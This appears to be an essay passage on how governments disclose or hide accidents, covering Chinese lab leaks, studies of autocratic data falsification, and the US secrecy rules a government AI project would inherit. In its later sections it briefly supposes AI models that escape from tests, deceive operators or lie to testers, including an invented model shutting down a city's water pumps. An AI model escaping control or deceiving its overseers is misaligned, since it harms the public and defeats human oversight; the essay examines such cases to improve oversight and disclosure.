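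China reported the outbreak on 22 April, 18 days after the woman went into hospital and five days after the man did. On 30 April a joint team of WHO and Chinese investigators entered the institute in protective suits, whereas the WHO team that came to Wuhan in 2021 did not inspect the virology institute's laboratories. WHO's regional director publicly criticised safety at the Beijing institute while the outbreak was still under way. On 18 May, WHO's *China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain* (2004) announced that the virus seemed to have stopped spreading. CIDRAP's *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reported nine cases.

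Investigators later found two earlier cases from February, so infections from the laboratory had begun about two months before the announcement. This is weak evidence of a cover-up, since doctors can easily mistake pneumonia in February for an ordinary winter illness.

In July the health ministry punished five officials at China CDC for letting the virus escape, and the centre's director, Li Liming, resigned. The dismissals in 2003 had been for hiding cases. Punishing officials for accidents may make laboratories more careful, but it also gives the next director a reason to conceal one.

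### Brucella in Lanzhou

Brucellosis is a bacterial disease of livestock that causes fever, joint pain and exhaustion in people. It rarely kills them, but the symptoms can last for years. A state-owned plant in Lanzhou, in north-western China, grew the bacteria in tanks to make animal vaccines. In July and August 2019, the plant used expired disinfectant, which did not kill all the bacteria in the waste gas from the tanks. The wind carried them in fine droplets to a veterinary research institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. *China's Lanzhou Reports Over 3,200 Brucellosis Cases Due to Vaccine Lab Fumes* (Zhang, 2020) gives the dates of the faulty emissions as 24 July to 20 August.

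Residents later told the magazine Caixin that they began to have fevers and sore joints around September. But nobody identified the outbreak until 28 November, when two students at the veterinary institute tested positive. The institute then tested 671 staff and students and found antibodies in 181, only one of whom had symptoms, according to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*. It was partly luck that the plant's neighbours included people who knew about animal diseases and could test for them.

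City and provincial officials held a briefing on 26 December, four weeks after the first positive tests. Residents first realised then that they might have been exposed, according to AsiaNews's (2020) summary of Caixin's report. The updates then stopped for more than eight months. On 14 September 2020 Caixin asked why, and the city released new figures the next day, according to Apple Daily's *More than 3,200 revealed to have contracted brucellosis in Gansu* (2020).

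Sixth Tone's *Over 3,200 People Test Positive for Brucellosis in Gansu, Officials Say* (2020) gives the September results in more detail. In *Brucellosis outbreak in China*, Fuchs (2020) noted in November that the city's health website still showed the September total, although Global Times, a party newspaper, had already reported a total twice as high. *Brucellosis Outbreak in China, 2019* (Lina, Kunasekaran and Moa, 2021) gives the count for the end of November.

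| Date | People tested | Positive | Share positive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2019 | 671, all at the veterinary institute | 181 | 27% | *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* |
| 14 September 2020 | 21,847 | 3,245 | 15% | Sixth Tone |
| 5 November 2020 | Not given | 6,620 | – | Global Times, cited by Fuchs |
| 30 November 2020 | 68,571 | 10,528 | 15% | Lina and colleagues |

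The total tripled between September and the end of November mainly because the city had tested three times as many people. The share of positive tests was about the same on both dates. The silence before September is harder to excuse. Testing 21,847 people takes more than a day, so the city must already have had many of the results when Caixin asked for them. Covid-19 was keeping health officials busy that year and may explain some of the delay, but they could have published the number with little work.

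The authorities blamed the plant more readily than they disclosed how many people it had infected. The plant apologised and lost its licence to make brucellosis vaccine, according to ABS-CBN News' *China lab leak infects thousands with bacterial disease*. It said it had "severely punished" eight workers, according to Newser's *Chinese factory leaks bacterial disease*, and by the end of November 3,244 people had signed compensation agreements. *A systematic analysis* notes that the authorities had still not published which vaccine strain caused the infections, or details of the patients' condition.

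### What made disclosure more likely

The Birmingham disclosure was the fastest and most complete of the three. Beijing's was fairly prompt but did not include the February cases. The Lanzhou authorities told the public about the leak within a month of detecting it, but did not reveal anything close to its true scale until the following September.

| | Birmingham | Beijing | Lanzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
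| Site | University laboratory | National civilian institute | State-owned vaccine plant |
| Patients | In hospital | In hospital | Mostly without symptoms when first tested |
| Spreads between people | Yes | Yes | Extremely rarely |
| Who could take the blame | The university | Managers at a national agency | The plant |
| Recent embarrassment | A London laboratory's smallpox leak killed two people in 1973 | The SARS cover-up of 2003 | None comparable |

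Contagion may explain much of the difference in how quickly governments disclosed these accidents. To stop smallpox or SARS, officials have to find everyone the patient has met, isolate or vaccinate them, and tell them why. In Birmingham this involved hundreds of people, who could hardly have kept it secret. Brucella infected people directly from the air and hardly ever passed between them, so officials in Lanzhou could stay silent without starting a second wave. But contagion clearly isn't enough by itself, because officials hid SARS for months in 2003, when it was just as contagious.

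Recent embarrassment probably led officials in Beijing to disclose the 2004 accident. They had seen a minister lose his job over hidden SARS cases, and foreign governments were watching for the disease to return. This effect may fade over time, which would fit the slower disclosure in Wuhan 16 years later, but the two outbreaks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Disclosure is also easier for a government that can blame someone else. Soon after the Birmingham outbreak, the MP Doug Hoyle pointed out in a debate recorded in Hansard that the Health and Safety Executive could prosecute the university but not a National Health Service laboratory, which had the Crown's legal immunity. The minister replied that safety law still bound Crown laboratories and that one of them had just agreed to stop some dangerous work. A state laboratory might therefore obey the inspectors, but it would never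 have to answer a prosecution in open court, where much of the Birmingham evidence came out. Still, China disclosed the Beijing accident even though the institute belonged to the national government, so having a local body to blame is not essential.

All three sites were civilian, so these cases can't show whether a government would be as open about an accident at a military one. After the leak from the military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union also had patients in hospital and could have blamed the laboratory's staff, but it attributed the anthrax outbreak to meat. The most likely reason is that the laboratory's work was military, and admitting the leak could have exposed an illegal weapons programme. Soviet officials were also under less pressure to warn anyone because anthrax, like brucellosis, hardly ever spreads between people.

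## Whether a free press and elections reduce concealment: the statistical evidence

Reporters were already outside the site when the missile exploded near Damascus, Arkansas, while the Soviet press could print nothing about the explosion at Mayak. This contrast suggests that a free press and elections make accidents harder to hide, but a few famous cases can't show how large the difference is, or whether wealth or competent administration explains it. Economists and political scientists have tried to answer these questions with data from many countries.

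### What the databases leave out

Databases don't include accidents that stay hidden. Suppose an open country and a secretive one each have 100 serious accidents in ten years. The open country admits 90, while the secretive one admits 20 and outsiders discover ten more. A researcher who counts known accidents finds 90 in the open country and 30 in the secretive one, which makes the secretive country look three times as safe. She would also estimate that the secretive country hides a third of its accidents, when it hides 80 per cent.

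Researchers get around this problem by studying things that governments report and outsiders can also measure, such as economic growth and deaths. Accidents in general can't be checked this way, so the best evidence is about how honestly governments report statistics, and it applies only indirectly to accidents.

Governments can also undermine the second measure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers estimated the true toll from excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier years would lead one to expect. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths, according to *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022). The German broadcaster DW reported that one international dataset of deaths had no figures for more than 100 countries, though many poor countries lack the means to count deaths quickly. WHO filled such gaps with a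 statistical model that used the official COVID-19 toll as one of its inputs. A government that reported few COVID-19 deaths therefore also got a lower estimate of its excess deaths, which made it look more honest than it was.

### Famines and newspapers

The best-known claim about openness and disaster comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. According to *Democracies and Famines* (2016), Sen reasoned that journalists alert the country to the danger, opposition politicians attack the government for ignoring it, and voters can remove a government that lets people starve.

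Sen mainly contrasted China with India. Besley and Burgess's *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* cites estimates that China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people. India has had no major famine since independence. Sen thought censorship had also misled China's own leaders, because local officials competing for favour reported harvests that did not exist.

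Critics have found exceptions to Sen's claim. In *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, Rubin (2008) describes a country with a free press, pluralistic institutions and a government that took food security seriously. He blames the famine on worsening relations with the foreign donors on whom Malawi's weak government depended. A defender of Sen could reply that Malawi was not a fully functioning democracy, but the claim becomes untestable if any country that has a famine is ruled out as a democracy. Democracies also tend to be richer, which protects people from famine with or without a free press.

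Besley and Burgess avoided some of these problems by comparing 16 Indian states, all democratic, between 1958 and 1992. They tested whether state governments distributed more extra food after failed harvests where newspaper circulation was higher. A 10 per cent fall in food production was associated with a 1 per cent rise in public food distribution in a state with median circulation, and a 2.28 per cent rise in a state at the 75th percentile. Spending on flood relief followed a similar pattern. Governments also responded more strongly where more people had voted in the previous election and where the main parties were closely matched.

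Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the result, and Hindi and English papers had no detectable effect. This makes it less likely that education or general prosperity was the cause, since either should have raised sales of Hindi and English papers too. Besley and Burgess also used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, since party-owned papers tend to sell less. The result held, but this test works only if ownership has no connection with relief spending except through circulation.

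The study measures how governments responded, not what they disclosed. A state government would know about a flood without reading the newspapers, but it acted because voters would find out if it did nothing. For accidents, the more useful finding may be that the local press mattered most, as it did at Damascus.

### Growth seen from space

Night-time lights give a more direct test of honesty because they tend to brighten with economic activity, satellites can measure them, and governments can't easily fake them. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared the lights with official figures for gross domestic product (GDP). For the same growth in lights, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker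 Friedman Institute, the sample covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and an autocracy with true growth of 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent.

Economic growth in autocracies might simply produce less extra light than growth elsewhere. Martinez adjusted for many economic differences that could have this effect, but the timing of the discrepancy is more persuasive evidence of exaggeration. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), he found that the discrepancy widened when governments had more reason to lie, such as in years of low growth and before elections. So an election can encourage a government to falsify its record if nobody is free to check it.

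In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez explained that autocracies inflated public investment and government consumption, which outsiders could not check, but not figures that third parties could verify, such as foreign trade.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, tested how much Martinez's conclusion depended on a few data points. Removing a carefully chosen 2.8 per cent of the observations would reverse it, but they proved that removing 0.7 per cent or less could not. Other researchers have reversed the conclusions of several influential economics papers by removing less than 0.5 per cent of the data, so Martinez's is more robust than some, though it still depends heavily on a small minority of the observations.

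### Counting the pandemic's dead

Early in the pandemic, official figures suggested that autocracies had lower COVID-19 death rates than democracies. Neumayer and Plümper tested this by comparing official COVID-19 deaths with excess mortality from March 2020 to December 2021. Their more reliable sample covered 93 countries that published deaths from all causes. They adjusted for infection and vaccination rates, age, income, the strictness of restrictions and the effectiveness of government.

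On average, the gap between excess and official deaths was 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million people, that difference is 6,350 deaths a month. Autocracies had lower official death rates, but weak evidence suggested that their excess mortality was somewhat higher.

When Neumayer and Plümper added countries whose excess deaths WHO had estimated with its model, bringing the total to 158, the association between regime and the gap shrank by about two-fifths, as one would expect if the model's estimates miss some of the underreporting. In this larger sample, the association was also no longer statistically significant with one of the alternative measures of democracy.

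A gap between excess mortality and reported COVID-19 deaths does not prove that anyone lied. Excess mortality includes people who died because hospitals were full, and it misses some COVID-19 deaths because lockdowns also prevented deaths from flu. The adjustment for infections also relies on official figures, so a country that tested few people would seem to have had a mild epidemic, and its extra deaths would look suspicious. Neumayer and Plümper accept that they can't prove intent for particular countries, except Belarus, which they say clearly fabricated its figures. Belarus never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021.

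Governments can lower a reported death toll without falsifying records by counting only patients who tested positive, or only those who died in hospital. A government that wanted to report few AI accidents could define "accident" just as narrowly.

### Exceptions on both sides

Democracies have also hidden pandemic deaths. Elections did not prevent concealment in New York State, but an independent official, the state's attorney general, exposed it within a year. In January 2021 she reported that the state's published count of nursing-home deaths left out many residents who had died in hospital. The state then raised the number from about 8,500 to more than 12,000. An aide to the governor told legislators that the administration had held back figures partly because it feared a federal investigation.

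India is harder to interpret. WHO estimated that the country had 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about ten times its official COVID-19 toll, and the Indian government rejected the estimate. Much of the gap may have had nothing to do with deceit, because many deaths in India go unregistered or lack a medically certified cause. A free press can embarrass a government that hides its figures, but it can't make up for data that were never collected. Knutsen and Kolvani, two political scientists at the University of Oslo, argue that honest reporting of COVID-19 deaths depends on democracy and a capable state together.

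Autocracies sometimes disclose damaging information. China announced the 2004 SARS infections at its Beijing institute fairly promptly. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning, in north-eastern China, publicly admitted that local governments there had falsified fiscal data from 2011 to 2014.

### When an autocrat wants bad news

The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin offered an explanation for such differences in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). Their model assumes that a ruler struggles to find out what his officials are doing.

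1. The ruler depends on officials to run the economy, but he can't see how well they do it, and they have every reason to report success.
2. A freer press exposes bad officials, so he can reward good work and punish failure. Officials try harder, and the country produces more for him to tax.
3. Citizens read the same newspapers. If they learn that the ruler himself is failing, they may overthrow him.
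4. He allows more press freedom only if the gain from better officials is worth the added risk.

Some invented numbers show how oil changes the choice. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year under censorship and would collect 110 with a freer press, but the press adds a 5 per cent chance that he loses everything. His expected income with the freer press is 95 per cent of 110, or 104.5, so he should allow it. If he also has an oil field that yields 400 a year however badly his officials behave, he collects 500 under censorship. With the freer press he can expect 95 per cent of 510, or 484.5, so he should censor.

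Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that media were less free in countries with more oil, especially in non-democracies, even after allowing for lasting differences between countries. This finding supports the model's prediction about press freedom but does not test whether freer autocracies disclose more accidents.

If the model is right, autocrats should tolerate bad news when they badly need competent officials and feel safe from revolt. They should also prefer news that discredits subordinates. That goes slightly beyond the model, but it fits the way Beijing blamed local officials after the outbreak in Wuhan. Gorbachev championed glasnost in early 1986, while the price of Soviet oil exports was collapsing. This also fits the model, but it is weak support because it is a single case and glasnost had many other causes.

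A ruler who seeks honest reports privately, to avoid the risk of a free press, may not get them, because the officials he wants to check on often control the private channels too. The Soviet government executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. The executions are unlikely to have encouraged later census officials to be accurate. More recently, *Encouraged to Cheat?*, a study of how Russian regions underreported COVID-19 deaths, identifies federal incentives and officials' career concerns as causes.

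China has tried something in between, by requiring city governments to publish information on social media. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, studied 292 cities from 2011 to 2019, again checking official GDP against night-time lights. The cities overstated their growth by 2.3 percentage points on average. Joining WeChat, China's most popular social media platform, was associated with a fall of about half a percentage point in this overstatement, but this average is only weakly significant and combines opposite effects.

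Wang and colleagues measured civic engagement by how often residents sued the government or commented on its message boards. Their main estimates imply that WeChat reduced the exaggeration by about 1.3 points in a city one standard deviation above the average in engagement, and increased it by about a third of a point in a city one standard deviation below. Posts with specific economic data were associated with less exaggeration, and promotional posts with more.

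Wang and colleagues checked whether more honest cities had been keener to use WeChat. They looked at sulphur dioxide emissions, which cities also misreport but did not have to publish on social media. WeChat made no detectable difference to that misreporting, so general honesty probably isn't the explanation. Publishing numbers seems to have reduced misreporting where residents were willing to challenge the figures, even without competitive elections.

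### Do these averages apply to classified programmes?

The statistical findings apply only in part to classified programmes, which are closed in every kind of regime. Millions of people can see a famine or know someone who died of COVID-19, and a free press lets them compare what they know with what the government says. But only a few hundred people with security clearances may know about a classified test, and newspapers can't report it unless one of them talks. The studies also give averages for whole countries, and an autocracy that overstates growth by 35 per cent isn't necessarily 35 per cent more likely to hide an accident.

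Martinez's finding about trade and public investment is probably more useful here than his comparison of regimes. If governments lie mostly where outsiders can't check, a democracy's classified programmes may be much less honest than its published statistics. The American and British denials of the Lakenheath fire fit this, as does Britain's cover-up of the strontium leak at Windscale. This is an inference, since Martinez did not study secret programmes or how honest democracies are about things nobody can check.

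The model also suggests that press freedom would not help a president or party leader get honest reports from the managers of a secret AI project, because journalists can't see inside it. The leader needs such reports as much as any dictator needs them from his officials, but would have to rely on inspectors with clearances, whom the managers might mislead or win over.

The type of regime should matter more once an accident has effects outside the site. If an AI system developed in secret shut down a hospital's computers, local reporters in a democracy could interview the staff and publish what they learned, and opposition politicians could demand an explanation. In an autocracy, censors could suppress the same reports. But if the only sign of danger was an alarming result inside the laboratory, reporters in both countries would have nothing to investigate unless someone leaked it.

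## The secrecy rules a government-run AI project would inherit

If the only sign of danger is a test result inside a classified project, secrecy law largely determines who may be told. Nobody has written secrecy law for advanced AI, so an American government project would start with the existing rules for weapons, intelligence and defence contractors.

### Routes to government control

Some people on the American left, such as Ackerman in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), want the government to seize the AI companies outright. Others, such as the R Street Institute in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reject any takeover. But the government could gain much of the same control without owning the companies.

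The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president two kinds of power over companies, as Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). The president can make a company accept a contract and put the government's orders ahead of other customers', and the government regularly uses the Act to get this priority. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities across the economy, but presidents have seldom used this power since the 1950s.

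*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that a president could use the Act to control the supply of computing power. This would stop other developers from training frontier models and give the government a monopoly without nationalising any of them. The paper acknowledges that lawyers dispute this reading. It is also unclear whether the Act lets the government demand a product that a company doesn't sell, and companies may normally refuse such orders.

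On 24 February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* reported that the Pentagon had threatened to use this power against Anthropic. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. Rozenshtein thought the government had an arguable case for demanding the existing model without those contract terms, and a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain it. By the end of that week, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead.

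This designation cost Anthropic much more than one contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. It also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. In August the court ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A week later, an official insisted that the designation still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). By the time of the February threat, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms. The government can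 evidently gain a good deal of control through threats that a court might rule illegal.

It is unclear how much of the Defense Production Act is still in force. Congress had extended most of it only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In August, the service's report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* described a bill to renew it. In October, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration planned to use the Act's funding to raise fuel production. That plan doesn't show that Congress had renewed the Act's power to compel contracts, which is separate from its financial incentives.

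Ordinary contracts and investments are probably a likelier route to government control. The US government already owned shares in 40 companies by November 2026, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). In a June memo, the president called for closer partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). When a company takes on classified work, it accepts the government's security rules, and its staff obtain clearances and sign lifelong nondisclosure agreements.

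### What officials may classify

Most American classification rests on a presidential order, currently the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirmed in August that this order still sets the rules. An official may classify information only if the government produced, owns or controls it, or if someone else produced it for the government. The information must also fit one of eight categories, and its release must be reasonably likely to damage national security.

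The condition about ownership and control would matter a great deal for AI. In the invented example of a laboratory whose model escaped and stopped a city's water pumps, the order would not normally let an official classify the logs if the laboratory was a private company testing its own model for its own purposes. If the company ran the same test under a government contract, the logs could qualify for classification, and they would easily fit the category that covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems".

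The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Whether this rule protects a warning depends on the official's purpose in classifying it. A report on the escaped model would embarrass the project, and it would also reveal to foreign governments what the model can do. An official could classify the report to protect that information and also be glad to avoid the embarrassment. The order also forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it, but gives nobody the right to enforce that rule in court.

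Most classification applies a decision that has already been made. An official decides once that a type of information is secret, and everyone who later writes about it has to mark it the same way. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million of these derivative ones, more than 800 for each original. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* gives these figures and notes that the government has published no usable count since. If a classification guide for an AI project made the results of all capability tests secret, an engineer would have to mark an alarming result secret too, even if nobody had considered whether the public should know about it.

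People with clearances who think a classification is wrong may challenge it, and the order forbids agencies to retaliate. They can appeal to a panel of senior officials, and only the president can overturn its rulings. But in August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed their own deadlines. Information stays classified for ten years by default, though officials can set a term of up to 25. In exceptional cases, officials can also declassify information early if the public interest outweighs the need for secrecy, so a government that wanted to publish an AI warning would not need a new law.

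### Information that is secret from the start

Nuclear weapons information falls under a stricter rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts how Congress continued the Manhattan Project's controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and created a category called Restricted Data. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen who works it out from library books.

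*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains how the rule might apply to AI. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources, but the government argued that he had combined them in a way nobody had published before. A judge temporarily banned publication. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

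A model that assembles a nuclear bomb design from public sources would be doing roughly what Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think its answer could count as Restricted Data. If the design could be recovered from open weights, the weights might count too. If a company's tests showed that its model could design a bomb, publishing the details might therefore be illegal, even if the company had no government contract.

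The rule covers only nuclear information. No comparable statute makes other AI research secret from the start, so a private company may publish evidence that its model deceives its operators or escapes from tests, unless a contract or another law forbids it.

### The crash report that no judge read

An old lawsuit shows how a government can withhold an accident report that contains few secrets. On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying its release would harm national security and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge offered to read the report in private. When the government would not let him, he ruled for the widows.

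In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court overturned his ruling by six votes to three, without reading the report either. The Court held that the government may keep evidence out of court if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would expose military secrets, and that judges should not automatically insist on seeing the evidence first. Courts still apply this rule, known as the state secrets privilege. The widows settled for less than the trial court had awarded.

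In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found the declassified report online. The report mentioned the secret equipment but gave no details of how the equipment worked. It said the Air Force had failed to make changes to the aircraft that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of an engine fire.

The families asked the courts to reopen the case, alleging fraud, and lost. A federal appeals court accepted in 2005 that the Air Force might have been trying to protect details of the bomber. This is possible, although the Soviet Union had already built a copy of the B-29 by the time the Air Force withheld the report. Whether or not officials lied, the Air Force decided that a report on its own negligence was too dangerous to release, and no judge checked that decision. The ban on classifying information to hide errors was not introduced until 1972, and it would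 not guarantee a different result today. If a federal AI project hurt someone, the government could use the same privilege to keep the logs out of court.

### Requests, complaints and Congress

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under FOIA, but the law's first exemption lets agencies withhold properly classified information. Other exemptions cover companies' trade secrets and information protected by a separate statute, including Restricted Data and details of intelligence sources. An agency can also refuse to say whether a record exists. It may classify an unclassified record after receiving a request for it if the record turns out to be sensitive and the agency's head or a senior official personally takes part.

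A person who asks for "all reports of AI models escaping from tests" might therefore not even learn whether any had escaped. She could sue, and since 1974 judges have been able to read disputed documents privately. But they usually defer to an agency's sworn explanation of why disclosure would be dangerous.

Employees know what to look for, but they can't legally take classified information to a newspaper. Intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, and through the inspector general to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious problem in running an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. A manager could try to describe a disagreement over whether a model is safe as a policy disagreement.

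Contractors have some protection of their own under a 2013 law, made permanent in 2016, that covers those who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that AI researchers may struggle to meet this test, because experts disagree about which dangers are real and when they might arrive. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

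The paper also recommends a formal channel for dissent, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would review each technical objection. A representative could present the objection so that the employee stayed anonymous. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

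These would improve upward reporting, but none of the paper's seven main safety features requires the project to inform the public. Some information might get out through the Defense Department's inspector general, whose reports to Congress become public within 60 days, minus any parts that could harm national security. But inspectors general are not fully independent. The defence secretary can stop an investigation that touches on sensitive intelligence or operational plans, though he must give Congress his reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

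Congress can demand documents, hold hearings and refuse money, but only for projects it knows about. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from most members of Congress. Today the executive branch must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities and report its most restricted defence programmes to the defence committees. For a few of those programmes, the defence secretary can limit the details to the committees' senior members.

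A member of Congress who learns of a concealed accident can reveal it in an official proceeding without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what members say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. Few members have done the same, partly because Congress can discipline its members and restrict their future access to secrets.

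### Would AI safety laws apply?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. But the Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a private company runs them. Each member state also remains responsible for its own national security. A European government could therefore build a military AI system without reporting its accidents under the Act.

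The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a company sold the same system to ordinary customers in Europe, the Act would apply to that use. It would not normally apply to an American model that stayed inside a government laboratory and was not sold in Europe. An accident during development could therefore fall outside the Act even if the developer planned to sell the model later.

Under the Constitution, American states can't regulate the federal government without the consent of Congress, so California could not make a federal laboratory file incident reports. State laws that treat everyone alike can sometimes bind private contractors. But California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so a federal agency could write secrecy terms that override the state's reporting duty. Zhang and Henderson add that the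 Atomic Energy Act may already prevent states from regulating the risk that AI will reveal nuclear information.

A company that did both commercial and classified work would probably still have to report accidents on the commercial side. The same model might be running on both sides, and an alarming result would then become public or stay secret depending on which team found it.

### The argument over secrecy

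The main argument for secrecy begins with the risk of theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI companies were failing to protect their models and research from China, and that the government would eventually take charge. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote a memo criticising its security. Arnold (2025) also warns in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that American laboratories are vulnerable and that proper defences will take years to build.

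*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed study of what a government-run AI project would need. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including staff at AI companies and former intelligence operatives, and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of years of work at once. Harris and Harris want secure data centres, closer vetting of staff and tight control of information about major decisions. Parts of their report are blacked out.

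They argue for oversight along with secrecy. They want staff to have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. They want the overseers to talk directly to researchers, because companies now use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. But the overseers would still work inside the secure project.

In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would leave too few people looking for dangers. He would keep the weights secret but publish what the newest systems can do and why their developers think they are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The estimate is a guess, but the difference between a few dozen reviewers and several thousand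 is large even if most of them contribute little.

Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the AI race more dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would learn of a secret project anyway. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Harris and Harris unintentionally strengthen this argument. They report that everyone they asked agreed the project would use too much energy to hide from adversaries. If China has also penetrated the laboratories, secrecy would at first keep more from the American public than from Beijing. Harris and Harris would reply that better security can stop the spying, in which case secrecy would protect something valuable. But if the spying continues, secrecy would prevent the public from seeing what the project is doing while gaining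 the country little.

The two sides are also partly arguing about different information. A thief wants the weights, the training methods and the code. A report that a model lied to its testers or escaped from a network need not contain any of these, and it might make a rival more careful. Some warnings are harder to separate from secret information. If a test shows that a model has found a way to make a deadly virus more contagious, the proof that the model is dangerous may include the method. A rival can also learn from capability test results how far ahead the project is.

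Executive Order 13526 already tells officials to put a small amount of secret material in a separate annex where practicable, so that others can read the rest. An agency could therefore disclose that a model had escaped, how long it was loose and what harm it did, while withholding the flaw it had used. But the order does not require anyone to publish the unclassified part, so an agency might choose not to.

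According to Harris and Harris, Aschenbrenner expected alarming demonstrations or accidents to prompt the national security agencies to lock down the laboratories. If he is right, early warnings would be public, but the lockdown would hide later ones.

### Reviewers with clearances

A middle course is to give independent experts security clearances and let them inspect the project. They could see the logs and test the models without making the weights public. American nuclear history provides some support for this, because the physicists who criticised weapons safety in 1990 had access to secret information and still reported to Congress in public.

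Reviewers who can only advise in private are less useful as a public safeguard. During the Manhattan Project, a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the bomb, but they were not members of the committee. Other project scientists disagreed with the panel's conclusions and wrote the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, which both opposed using the bomb on Japan without warning. The public read neither document before the bombing.

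*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a stronger body: a civilian board that would include technical experts and have the power to stop the project from training a new model or using it internally. Before each major stage, the project's technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue. Congress would have to pass a law to give the board this authority. Qualified members would also be hard to find, because many AI experts would already work for the project or its contractors.

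A board like this could address much of the worry about theft and make it harder for managers to suppress a warning. It could not replace the thousands of outside researchers Kokotajlo wants, and it would inform the public only if the law let its members publish their findings. Outsiders would find it hard to trust the board if the president had chosen its members and could dismiss them or forbid them to speak.

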